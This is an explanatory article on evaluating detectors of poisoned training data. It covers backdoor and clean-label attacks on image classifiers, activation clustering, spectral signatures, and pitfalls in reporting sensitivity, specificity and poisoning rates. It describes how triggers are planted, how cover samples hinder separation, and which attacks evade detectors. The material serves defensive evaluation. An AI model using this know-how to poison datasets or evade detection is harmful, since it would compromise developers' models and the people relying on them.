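# Sensitivity and specificity in scoring detectors of poisoned training data

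## What a poisoned-sample detector looks for

A poisoned-sample detector is a program that inspects a machine-learning model's training data and flags examples an attacker may have planted there. Few developers make all of their own data. They scrape it from the web, pay crowdworkers for it or download collections that strangers assembled, and an outsider could plant examples through any of these routes. The attacker may need to control only a small share of the data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a huge set of web images, by buying expired domains that the set still pointed to, and that this share would have been enough for an attack.

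Researchers usually score a detector by its sensitivity, the percentage of poisoned samples it flags, and its specificity, the percentage of clean samples it doesn't flag. Both scores are easier to interpret if you know what poisoned samples are and how a detector distinguishes them from clean ones.

### Backdoor poisoning

Some poisoning attacks lower a model's overall accuracy, which the developer notices in testing. Backdoor poisoning is harder to notice. The attacker arranges the training data so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. The best-known early example is a street-sign classifier that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built in *BadNets* (2017), which classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a yellow Post-it note on it. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%, so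 a user who tested the model on ordinary photographs would have accepted it.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each. Suppose an attacker adds a small pattern to 500 of the cat images and changes their labels to "dog". The cat class now holds 4,500 images, and the dog class holds 5,500, including the 500 altered cats. A developer unaware of this trains a classifier on all 50,000 images. The trained model still classifies ordinary cats as cats, but it classifies a cat with the pattern as a dog.

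Cat is the source class here, the one the poisoned images came from. Dog is the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. The class pair is cat to dog.

Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, ran this attack on nine class pairs, including cat to dog, poisoning 10% of the source class each time. When the trigger was a single recoloured pixel, the models correctly classified at least 95% of the ordinary test images but no more than 3% of the source-class test images that carried the pixel. Five hundred poisoned images is a reasonable number, but fewer can work. In an attack on the bird class by Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, 250 poisoned images made the model classify 74.2% of the marked test images as birds, and 500 raised that to 89.8%. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed above 92% in both cases, about the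 same as for a model trained on clean data.

### When the labels are correct

A patient person could find the 500 cats by eye, because they are pictures of cats in a folder of dogs. This is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker gives the sample a false label. Clean-label poisoning leaves the label correct, so there is no mislabelled image to spot. Armory's *Poisoning* page, part of the documentation for a test bed for machine-learning defences, describes one method. The attacker adds the trigger to real images of dogs and imperceptibly alters their pixels to weaken the features the network would use to recognise a dog. During training, the network learns to rely on the trigger instead. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a cat so that the model labels it a dog.

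Inspecting the images by eye does not help much. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned samples when the attack had changed the image but not the label.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against dirty-label attacks, the easier case for a detector. Unless a paper names a clean-label attack, its score probably measures how well the detector finds dirty-label samples.

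### Samples, models and incoming inputs

People use "backdoor detection" loosely for several tasks whose scores have little to do with each other. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) sorts these tasks by what the detector examines. A poisoned-sample detector examines training examples and decides, for instance, whether an image in the dog folder is poisoned. A model-level detector examines the finished network and decides whether it contains a backdoor, which it can do correctly without identifying any of the poisoned examples. An input filter checks each incoming image for a trigger after deployment, and it has to be quick because the rest of the system is waiting for its result.

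A detection rate of 95% therefore means 95% of poisoned images for a poisoned-sample detector, and 95% of backdoored networks for a tool that detects those. The two are easy to confuse because many poisoned-sample detectors train a network and look inside it, but they do this to judge the data.

That verdict comes either as a label for each sample or as a number for each sample. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module, part of an open-source library that includes several of these detectors, returns a report and a list with one entry per training example, where 1 stands for clean and 0 for poisoned. (This is a small trap. Anyone who feeds that list to a standard scoring function, with 1 as the "positive" class, will get sensitivity and specificity the wrong way round.)

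Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, scores every image with a given label. It takes the network's internal representation of each image, subtracts the average, and finds the direction in which the images vary most. Each image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction, and the method removes the images with the highest scores. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector that also scores along a direction, but first subtracts from each image whatever a blend of trusted clean images from the same class (30 by default) can reproduce. With either method, the defender still needs a cut-off score to decide which images to flag.

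### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduces a detector that labels samples as poisoned or clean almost directly. Later papers often use it as a baseline, and it is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included. The network has to learn the backdoor, or the later steps have nothing to find.
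2. Run every training image through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer. These are the numbers the network computes just before it settles on a class. Chen and colleagues found that on handwritten digits this layer alone worked better than several layers together.
3. Sort the activations by class label. In the example, all 5,500 images labelled "dog" go into one pile.
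4. Shrink each list of activations to about ten numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, a standard technique for this. The shrinking is necessary because distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows.
5. Split each pile in two with k-means. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until little changes.
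6. Decide whether either half is poison.

Ideally, k-means splits the dog pile into 5,000 dogs and 500 patterned cats. But it returns two clusters whatever the data look like, so it will also split a clean pile of frogs. Detection therefore depends heavily on step 6, for which Chen and colleagues offer more than one rule.

The simplest rule compares the sizes of the two clusters. An attacker usually poisons a minority of a class, so a lopsided split is suspicious, and the smaller cluster is the suspect. In tests of activation clustering, classes with 15% poison mostly split 85 to 15, while the ten clean classes split more evenly, though two of them split 70 to 30. Chan and Ong describe activation clustering as simply treating the smaller cluster as poisoned, and the Toolbox offers that as an option. Without a further check, this rule would have discarded between 30% and 47% of each of those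 clean classes.

Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means two clusters describe the data well. Clean classes scored from 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones from 0.09 to 0.33, so the ranges overlap a little.

The rule that Chen and colleagues preferred requires a second training run. The detector sets one cluster aside, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses that network to classify the images in the cluster. The new network should label most real dogs as dogs, but it should label most of the patterned cats as cats because it has not learned to connect the pattern with dogs. The detector then divides the number of images that keep their original label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and treats the cluster as poisoned if the result is below 1. In their tests,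 poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54.

Whichever rule the defender picks, it flags or clears a whole cluster at once, so one wrong decision can misclassify many images. Suppose k-means split the images labelled "dog" by light and dark colouring, into clusters of 2,500 and 3,000. A rule that picks the smaller cluster would flag 2,500 images, nearly all of them real dogs or at best a mixture of dogs and patterned cats, and would miss every patterned cat in the larger cluster.

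### Why the two groups should separate

The method relies on the network giving poisoned and clean images the same label for different reasons. The network labels a photograph of a dog "dog" because it detects features of dogs. It gives a photograph of a cat with the pattern added the same label because it detects features of cats together with the pattern. The activations one step before the output should therefore differ, even though the label is the same.

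There is decent evidence that training creates this separation and that it isn't already present in the images. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy by clustering activations, compared with 58.6% by clustering raw pixels. Tran and colleagues could not find their poison in raw pixels either. They argue that the trigger by itself predicts the label very well, so training amplifies it, which moves the poisoned images away from the clean ones inside the network.

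Chen and colleagues expect k-means to separate poisoned images from clean ones in a "dog" class before it splits the dogs by breed or by whether they are sitting or running. They argue that training requires the network to distinguish dogs from cats but not one kind of dog from another. They tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with relabelled 4s, 5s and 6s. K-means did not split the class by 7, 8 and 9, and it still separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.9% accuracy.

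That argument works well for digits, but it depends on the source and target classes being far apart inside the network, and cats and dogs may not be. Chan and Ong suspect the same, after activation clustering missed more than half the poison on some of their nine class pairs. The argument also looks weaker for clean-label poison, since a poisoned image of a dog still has some of a dog's features. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a study of malware classifiers in which activation clustering and spectral signatures both failed against clean-label backdoors.

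### Why an evaluator has to plant the poison

Suppose a detector flags 600 of the 5,500 images labelled "dog". Those 600 might include all 500 patterned cats or none of them, and a real defender has no list of the poisoned images to check against. Yang and colleagues assume a defender who does not know whether the data contain any poison, let alone how much, what trigger it uses or which class it targets. Checking the flagged images by hand is slow, is unreliable against clean-label poison, and cannot reveal poison that the detector missed.

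To score a detector, an evaluator has to act as the attacker. The evaluator plants poison in a dataset presumed clean, lists the altered images, runs the detector without showing it the list, and then compares the detector's flags with the list. The Toolbox has a function for this comparison, which needs the true status of every training example as an input. Armory also includes a "perfect filter" that removes exactly the poisoned samples, as a baseline for real filters. Its developers had to build this filter into the test code itself because no actual defence has the information it uses.

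Poisoning the training data does not always install a backdoor. Chen and colleagues could not install one in their traffic-sign classifier with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so they tested their detector at 15% and 33%. Yang and colleagues kept only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, which ruled out three of the four clean-label attacks on two of their three datasets. These choices are defensible, since there is little to detect in a network's activations if the network never learned the trigger. But the resulting scores only describe how well the detectors find poison that the model learned well.

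The samples listed as clean are also only assumed to be clean. If the original collection contained a cat accidentally mislabelled as a dog, that sample is listed as clean, and a detector that flags it scores lower on specificity.

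## Counting hits and errors

In this example, the detector flags 600 of the 5,500 images labelled "dog" and none in the other nine classes. The evaluator compares the flagged images with the list of planted ones and finds that 450 are patterned cats and 150 are ordinary dogs. Every image in the dataset falls into one of four categories.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 450 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
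| Clean | 150 false positives (FP) | 49,350 true negatives (TN) | 49,500 |
| Total | 600 | 49,400 | 50,000 |

A "positive" is an image the detector flagged, and "true" or "false" indicates whether the detector was right. A false negative is therefore a patterned cat that the detector missed. The usual scores are all fractions calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

| Score | Formula | In the example | Other names |
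|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 450 / 500 = 90% | true positive rate (TPR), recall, accuracy on poisoned samples |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 49,350 / 49,500 = 99.7% | true negative rate, accuracy on clean samples |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 150 / 49,500 = 0.3% | FPR, false alarm rate, 1 minus specificity |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 450 / 600 = 75% | positive predictive value |
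| Overall accuracy | (TP + TN) / all samples | 49,800 / 50,000 = 99.6% | accuracy, sometimes "detection accuracy" |

Sensitivity uses only the row of poisoned images, and specificity uses only the row of clean ones. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on how rare poisoned images are as well as on the detector.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy is the worst of the five measures to use as a single score, though it looks like the natural choice. A detector that flags nothing is 99% accurate, because it gets all 49,500 clean images right and only the 500 poisoned ones wrong. The detector in the table finds 90% of the poisoned images, yet its accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points higher. A detector that found all 500 poisoned images but raised 600 false alarms would be 98.8% accurate, which is lower than the score for flagging nothing.

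Detectors sometimes flag nothing. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) ran activation clustering on CIFAR-10 after poisoning 10% of the whole training set. In each of five runs, the method flagged none of the 50,000 images, although the trained models gave the attacker's answer on 97.2% of triggered test images. Its sensitivity was therefore 0%, its specificity 100% and its overall accuracy 90%.

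Precision is undefined when a detector flags nothing, and sensitivity is undefined when a dataset contains no poison, because each would be 0 divided by 0. The false positive rate can still be calculated on an unpoisoned dataset, so such a dataset is a useful control. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Tamang's version of activation clustering flagged nothing in three runs, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images in the other two. An average of precision leaves out runs with no flags, so a report should state how many runs the average covers. Tamang prints "n=2/5" beside one such average.

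### Rebuilding the table from published scores

Papers rarely print the four counts, but a reader can often work them out. One common score that helps is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is 0.82 in the example. F1 doesn't include true negatives, so a large number of clean images can't inflate it the way it inflates overall accuracy.

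*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) covers backdoors that an attacker plants by changing only labels. For trucks relabelled as deer in CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed threshold flagged 2,981 images, with a recall of 91.3% and an F1 of 0.611. The paper's table leaves out precision, but it can be calculated from these figures. F1 is twice the number of poisoned images caught, divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number poisoned, which means about 1,500 images were poisoned. The detector therefore caught about 1,370 poisoned images and flagged about 1,610 clean ones, for a precision of 46%.

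A second detector in the same table flagged only 61 images and had a recall of 4.1%, which means all 61 were poisoned. Its precision and specificity were 100%, but it missed more than 1,400 poisoned images. Its accuracy over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would be 97.1%.

### Reading the names

Chan and Ong define specificity as "the accuracy of clean sample classification" and sensitivity as the accuracy of poisoned sample classification. They print specificity first, the reverse of the order many readers expect. One of their entries for activation clustering is "59.2 / 6.4", which means the detector left 59.2% of clean images unflagged and caught 6.4% of the poisoned ones. It flagged the other 40.8% of clean images, and flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about 41% of the poisoned ones.

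The term "detection accuracy" is ambiguous because writers use it for sensitivity, overall accuracy, or the share of backdoored models that a model-level tool identifies. Readers can tell which one a paper reports only from the formula or a table of counts.

The term "detection success rate" is misleading because it suggests sensitivity but refers to precision. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) defines it for the spectral signatures method. The defender ranks all samples by suspicion and removes the top α × β × N, where α is the poisoning rate, β is a chosen multiple called the removal ratio, and N is the size of the training set. The detection success rate is the fraction of removed samples that are poisoned.

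The choice of β limits the score. If 500 of 50,000 images (1%) are poisoned and β is 1.5, the defender removes 750 images. Even a perfect ranking, with all 500 poisons at the top, gets a "success rate" of 67%. If β is 0.5, the defender removes 250 images and can score 100% while leaving half the poison in the data.

Some software may treat clean samples as the positive class. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 1 stands for clean. Its evaluation function returns the four counts as a "confusion matrix", the usual name for a two-by-two table like the one above, but the documentation does not state which class the matrix treats as positive. Users can check by adding the true positives to the false negatives. In the example, the sum should be 500, the number of planted poisons. If it is 49,500, the function treats clean as positive.

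Swapping the positive and negative classes exchanges sensitivity and specificity, and it also changes precision and F1. Precision becomes the share of unflagged images that are clean, which is 49,350 out of 49,400, or 99.9%. F1 rises from 0.82 to 0.998, although the detector is the same.

### The detector's accuracy and the model's

Papers on poisoning also report the trained model's accuracy, often in the column next to the detector's scores and sometimes under almost the same name. The detector is scored on how well it separates poisoned training images from clean ones, while the model is scored on how well it classifies test images, for example as cats or dogs.

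A model's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly, and it reveals very little about poisoning. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the data by stamping a small white square on images and relabelling them as class 0. Clean accuracy moved by at most 1.15 percentage points on MNIST and fell by at most 3.3 on Fashion-MNIST, but the poisoned models assigned class 0 to between 96.7% and 100% of test images stamped with the square. The random forest classifier's clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 84.55% both before the attack and after 5% poisoning.

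Khan and Abusaqer also tried plain label flipping, with random wrong labels and no trigger. At the 20% rate, this lowered one classifier's clean accuracy on MNIST by about 7 points, so a developer could have noticed it. They ran no detector in any of these experiments, so even high clean accuracy does not show whether anyone could find the poison.

Accuracy on triggered inputs is the share of triggered test images that the model still classifies correctly, so a working backdoor makes it low. This figure is easy to misread. In Chan and Ong's results for a trigger made from a faint overlaid picture, their detector's accuracy on poisoned training images ranged from 87.4% to 96.0%. The backdoored models' accuracy on poisoned test images ranged from 1.2% to 16.6% before repair and from 87.8% to 97.6% afterward. Someone who skims the paper for "accuracy on poisoned" could pick up any of the three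 ranges, and the detector's range is nearly the same as the repaired models' range.

*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) proposes a way to repair a backdoored model while it is in use, and abbreviates this model score to PA, for "poisoned accuracy". The method relies on a separate detector to pick out triggered inputs. In one experiment the detector's precision was only 90% or 80%, meaning that this share of the inputs it picked out were poisoned. The PA reported beside those percentages measures the repaired model.

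Armory's score for accuracy on poisoned test data covers all classes, although only images from the source class carry the trigger. The score can therefore be high even when the backdoor always works. For example, CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them cats. If cats are the source class, the backdoor works on every cat, and the model classifies 95% of the other images correctly, the score is 85.5%.

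Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. It can differ from the error rate on those images (100% minus accuracy), because a model can be wrong without giving the answer the attacker wanted. Suppose the target class is "dog" and the model sees 1,000 cat images containing the trigger. If it labels 900 "dog", 60 "cat" and 40 "horse", the attack success rate is 90% and the error rate is 94%. Hussain and colleagues found that some papers report the first figure as "attack success rate" and others report the second.

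Papers also differ in which test images carry the trigger. Armory adds it only to source-class images, while Khan and Abusaqer added it to images from every class except the target. For a backdoor that responds to the pattern only on cats, the first rule could give 100%, and the second would give about 11%, since cats are one of the nine remaining classes.

The attack success rate under defence, as Hussain and colleagues define it, deliberately measures the detector and the model together. It is the share of triggered inputs that get past the detector and also make the model produce the attacker's answer. A low value is good for the defender, but it could come from a good detector or from a backdoor that never worked well.

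### Ten per cent of what?

The 500 patterned cats are 10% of the source class (the original 5,000 CIFAR-10 cats), 9.1% of the target class (now 5,500 images), and 1% of the dataset. A paper may call any of these figures the poisoning rate.

Chan and Ong poisoned 10% of the source class in CIFAR-10, which is 500 images. Tamang also reports 10% on CIFAR-10, but as a share of the whole training set, which is 5,000 images, or ten times as many. At that rate, half of the images in the target class are poisoned.

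The poisoned share of a class is calculated differently for clean-label attacks. If the attacker alters 500 of the 5,000 dog images and leaves their labels alone, the class stays the same size and exactly 10% of it is poisoned. Yang and colleagues report the poisoned share of the whole dataset for both dirty-label and clean-label attacks, and for clean-label attacks they also report the share of the target class. It would be useful for other papers to do the same.

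The meaning of a poisoning fraction can change within one piece of software. In Armory, the setting "fraction_poisoned" is a fraction of the source class in a dirty-label backdoor attack, but a fraction of the entire dataset in Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack without a trigger. On CIFAR-10, a value of 0.1 poisons 500 images in the backdoor attack. In Witches' Brew it poisons 5,000 images from one class, which is every image in that class. Raising the value to 0.2 in Witches' Brew has no effect, because Armory caps the number at the size of the class.

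Evaluators sometimes create another poisoning rate when they choose which samples to show the detector. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on spiking neural networks, which process brief pulses. The attack's poisoning rate on one dataset was 10%. For the detection tests, the evaluators kept all 592 poisoned samples of the target class but at most 3,000 clean ones, so 16.5% of the inspected samples were poisoned. They calculate the detection scores from the inspected samples and state this in the paper; otherwise, a reader would assume the rate was 10%.

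Specificity also depends on which clean images are counted. The 150 wrongly flagged dog images are 0.3% of all clean images but 3% of clean dog images, so specificity is 99.7% over the whole dataset and 97% over the dog class, the class the detector searched. Precision is 75% either way, because all the flags were in the dog class.

The gap can be larger when a detector first picks out suspicious classes and clears the rest, as Yang and colleagues' does. Each cleared class adds thousands of clean images to the correct count. In the running example, a false positive rate of 2% over the dataset means 990 flagged clean images. If they are all dogs, the defender loses almost 20% of the real dogs. Chan and Ong's filter examines only the images in the class it has identified as the target, so the clean images in that class are the more informative denominator.

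Armory makes this kind of loss visible by logging how many samples a filter removes from each class. It also reports a figure called perplexity for how unevenly the false positives fall across classes. (The documentation describes perplexity as running from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfectly even spread, but the formula printed there can't go below 1. For the 150 dogs it gives 9.9. The reciprocal, 0.10, fits the description.)

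### Cover samples

Some attackers add the trigger to images but keep the correct labels; these images are called cover samples. In the running example, the attacker might add the pattern to 500 images of horses and keep the label "horse", so that the model learns to output "dog" only when the pattern appears on a cat. Cover samples can also make the poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones inside the network, and the Adap-Blend attack uses them for this purpose.

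An evaluator has to decide whether a flagged cover sample counts as a hit or a false alarm. The attacker tampered with it, but its label is right and it doesn't teach the model the attacker's answer. If the detector flags 400 of the 500 patterned horses, as well as the 450 cats and 150 ordinary dogs, its scores depend heavily on how the evaluator counts the horses.

| Treatment of cover samples | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
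|---|---|---|---|
| Count as poisoned | 850 / 1,000 = 85% | 48,850 / 49,000 = 99.7% | 850 / 1,000 = 85% |
| Count as clean | 450 / 500 = 90% | 48,950 / 49,500 = 98.9% | 450 / 1,000 = 45% |
| Leave out | 450 / 500 = 90% | 48,850 / 49,000 = 99.7% | 450 / 600 = 75% |

Precision for the same set of flags ranges from 45% to 85%, depending on the rule. If the detector had ignored all the horses, its sensitivity would have fallen to 45% under the first rule and stayed at 90% under the other two.

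Leaving cover samples out and reporting their flag rate separately (80% here) seems best, because a reader can then calculate the other two versions, as long as the paper also gives the number of cover samples. Yang and colleagues list the flag rate separately for the three attacks they tested that use cover samples.

### Poisons that fail

An altered training image does not always have the effect the attacker intended. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) studied clean-label attacks that make a model misclassify one particular image. For each of three attacks, they generated 200 altered pictures of ships, meant to make a network trained on them classify a chosen frog as a ship. They call the pictures that did not have this effect failed poisons. A considerable share of the poisons from the oldest attack failed, but very few from the most recent one did.

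The detector did not distinguish the failed poisons from clean images of ships. De Gaspari and colleagues argue that the poisons it misses are the failed ones, which would make its misses harmless. This argument has some merit, because a defender cares about the backdoor, and a failed poison does not help create one.

The effect on the score can be large, though. Suppose 40 of the 50 patterned cats that the detector missed had no effect on the model. Dropping those 40 from the count raises sensitivity from 90% to 450 / 460, or 97.8%. This is unfair unless the evaluator also drops any failed poisons among the 450 that the detector caught, because looking for failures only among the misses will raise almost any detector's score.

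In a backdoor attack, it may be unclear which images failed, because the model learns the trigger from all 500 together. An image that had no effect on one network might also work on another. It is more cautious to count every altered image in the main score and report a separate score for effective poisons second, using a test of effectiveness that doesn't depend on the detector's flags.

Whole attacks can also fail, and evaluators often discard failed attacks before they test a defence. De Gaspari and colleagues report defence results only for poisons that succeeded against an undefended model, so the undefended success rate in their comparison is 100% by construction.

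### Averages over attacks

Most papers test a detector against several attacks and put the average in the abstract. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, compared their own method with six others on CIFAR-10. One of the six, NONE, had an average sensitivity of 82.76%. It caught over 99% of the poison in four of the seven attacks, about 79% in two, and 21.08% in the last, a clean-label attack called SIG. The average doesn't show this weakness, and an attacker who knew about it would use SIG.

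An average sensitivity is also hard to interpret without the false positive rate. DBD, another method in Chen, Wu and Zhou's comparison, treats half of the dataset as poisoned whatever the attack, so flagging images at random at the same rate would catch about 50% of the poisoned ones. DBD's sensitivity averaged 70.70%, but it fell below 50% on two of the seven attacks, to 38.36% and 21.48%. A third method, SCALE-UP, flagged 40.63% of poisoned images and 40.81% of clean ones on average, so its flags gave essentially no information about which images were poisoned.

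Two detectors can have nearly the same average sensitivity but fail on different attacks, so the averages don't help a defender choose between them. *RPP* (2026) lists scores for ten attacks, which average to a sensitivity of 65.4% for spectral signatures and 65.6% for activation clustering. Against WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, spectral signatures caught 59.6% of the poison and activation clustering caught 23.1%. Against the Trojan attack, activation clustering did better, with 73.6% to spectral signatures' 60.2%. Both did well against BadNets, where spectral signatures caught 93.1% and activation clustering 97.8%, and both missed most of the poison from Narcissus, catching 12.1% and 9.3% respectively.

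Average sensitivity also depends on which attacks are included. Chen, Wu and Zhou tested the final models against nine attacks, but their table of detection scores covers only seven, so the 99.95% average sensitivity of their own method leaves out WaNet and A-Patch. Yang and colleagues average over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 but only nine on each of their other two datasets, where they dropped the three weak clean-label attacks. BAAT, the one remaining clean-label attack, counts for one ninth of the average on those two datasets, so a detector that found every dirty-label poison and no clean-label poison would still average 89%.

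## Setting the threshold and comparing detectors

When a detector gives each image a suspicion score, lowering the cut-off catches more poisoned images but also discards more clean ones. Its published sensitivity and specificity therefore apply to one cut-off, and could have been very different at another.

### How the cut-off trades one error for the other

Suppose a new detector scores the 5,500 images labelled "dog". The scores of the 5,000 real dogs form a bell curve around 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The scores of the 500 patterned cats form a curve of the same width around 70. The curves overlap, so no cut-off separates the two groups completely.

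| Flag scores above | Cats flagged | Sensitivity | Dogs flagged | Specificity (dog class) | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 489 | 97.7% | 2,500 | 50.0% | 0.48 |
| 60 | 421 | 84.1% | 793 | 84.1% | 0.68 |
| 65 | 346 | 69.1% | 334 | 93.3% | 0.62 |
| 70 | 250 | 50.0% | 114 | 97.7% | 0.48 |
| 75 | 154 | 30.9% | 31 | 99.4% | 0.30 |
| 80 | 79 | 15.9% | 7 | 99.9% | 0.16 |

Youden's index, in the last column, is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or sensitivity minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for a detector that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. It gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, although here the first equals 5 cats and the second 50 dogs. Moving the cut-off from 60 to 65 makes the index worse, although many defenders would accept missing 75 more cats if the detector wrongly flags 459 fewer dogs.

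A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.921.

AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require a cut-off. But it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and few defenders would throw away 40% of their clean data. A more practical score is sensitivity at a fixed, low false positive rate. At a cut-off of about 73.3, this detector flags only 1% of the dogs and catches 186 of the cats (37%).

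### Equal areas, different detectors

A second detector might score 421 of the cats above every dog but be unable to distinguish the other 79 from dogs at all. Its AUROC would be 0.921, which is 0.842 for the 421 cats plus half of 0.158 for the rest. At a 1% false positive rate, it would catch 84% of the cats, more than twice as many as the first detector.

The gap is even wider if all 500 cats score higher than 4,605 of the dogs but lower than the other 395, which look odd. The AUROC is again 0.921, but a defender who flags the top 1% gets 50 dogs and no cats.

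(The label "AUC" isn't always about a detector. *RPP* prints an AUC column under the heading "No Defense", where no detector is running, so those figures seem to describe the classifier.)

### When the score points the wrong way

An AUROC near 0 means that the score separates the groups well but in reverse, with clean samples scoring higher than poisoned ones. Sometimes the cause is a coding mistake. *RPP*'s score is low for poisoned images, so a standard AUROC function, which treats high scores as a sign of poison, would return 0.05 instead of 0.95 unless the score is reversed first.

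Choosing a score's direction is harder when the right direction changes with the attack. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, tested filters for incoming inputs on a set of traffic-sign images. A distance-based score had an AUROC of 0.97 against BadNets but 0.22 against SSBA, an attack that gives each image its own invisible trigger. Reversing the score would raise the second figure to 0.78 but lower the first to 0.03, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which direction to use.

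### Removing a fixed number of images

In the spectral signatures method of Tran and colleagues, the defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from every class. The defender therefore doesn't need to choose a cut-off score. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of source code.

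With a limit of 500, the method removes 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 7,500 in total. If it ranks the images perfectly, it removes all 500 patterned cats and 7,000 clean images, for a specificity of 85.9% over the dataset. If it misses every patterned cat, it removes 7,500 clean images, for a specificity of 84.8%. The defender's assumed limit therefore determines specificity to within about one percentage point, however well the detector ranks the images.

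Specificity is much higher if the evaluator tells the method which class to inspect. The method then removes only 750 images, all labelled "dog", so its specificity is between 98.5% and 99.5% over the whole dataset and between 85% and 95% within the dog class.

A wrong limit does more damage. If the defender assumes 100 poisoned images when there are 500, the method removes 150 images from the dog class, so its sensitivity can't exceed 30%. If the defender assumes 1,000, the method removes 1,500, including at least 1,000 real dog images. On a dataset with no poison, a limit of 500 still removes 15% of the images.

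*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) shows how little specificity can reveal under such a rule. The paper tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. The evaluators specified which class was poisoned, and the method flagged the top 15% of its images, 135 in all. The class contained 100 poisoned images, but for most class pairs the method found none of them. The 15% figure implies that the class also held 800 clean images. If so, specificity was 83% in those failures and would have been 96% if the method had caught every poisoned image. The paper attributes the failures to a lack of separation between poisoned and clean images. But random flagging would have found about 15 poisoned images, so the poisoned images must have been less likely than the clean ones to get an extreme score.

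Tran and colleagues prove that their ranking works when the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. This condition requires a distance of at least 8.1σ for 500 cats among 5,500 images, and at least 15.7σ for 125 cats among 5,125. The method can still work on data that don't meet the condition.

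A better ranking can improve results without changing the number of images removed. SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first estimates the average and spread of the clean images, using statistics that a minority of poison can't distort much. It then rescales the data so that clean images vary about equally in every direction, which makes the poison stand out more. Like spectral signatures, it needs an assumed number of poisoned images and removes 1.5 times that number.

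In one test, with 500 poisoned images and 750 removals, scoring the rescaled images along a single direction left 118 poisoned images in the data, while a score that used several directions left none. Sensitivity rose from 76.4% to 100%, but specificity within the class rose only from 92.6% to 95%. Specificity changes less because, when the number of removals is fixed, each extra poisoned image caught spares one clean image, and clean images are far more numerous.

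Some methods don't flag a fixed share of the data. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) train a reference network to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible and to unlearn clean images. Their loss, which measures how badly the network's prediction fits the label, has a fixed upper limit. They split the data at half that limit, so the number of images on each side depends on the data. This works only if the network gives poisoned images low losses and clean images high ones. Some clean images, mostly from the target class, still ended up on the poisoned side, so the method includes another step to recover them.

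### Calibrating on trusted clean samples

A defender who has some images known to be clean can use their scores to set the cut-off. *RPP* does this with split conformal calibration, which limits the false positive rate without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution.

The detector adds random noise to an image and records the largest change in any of the network's class probabilities, averaged over three noisy copies. A trigger tends to keep the network's prediction steady, so the probabilities should change less for poisoned images than for clean ones.

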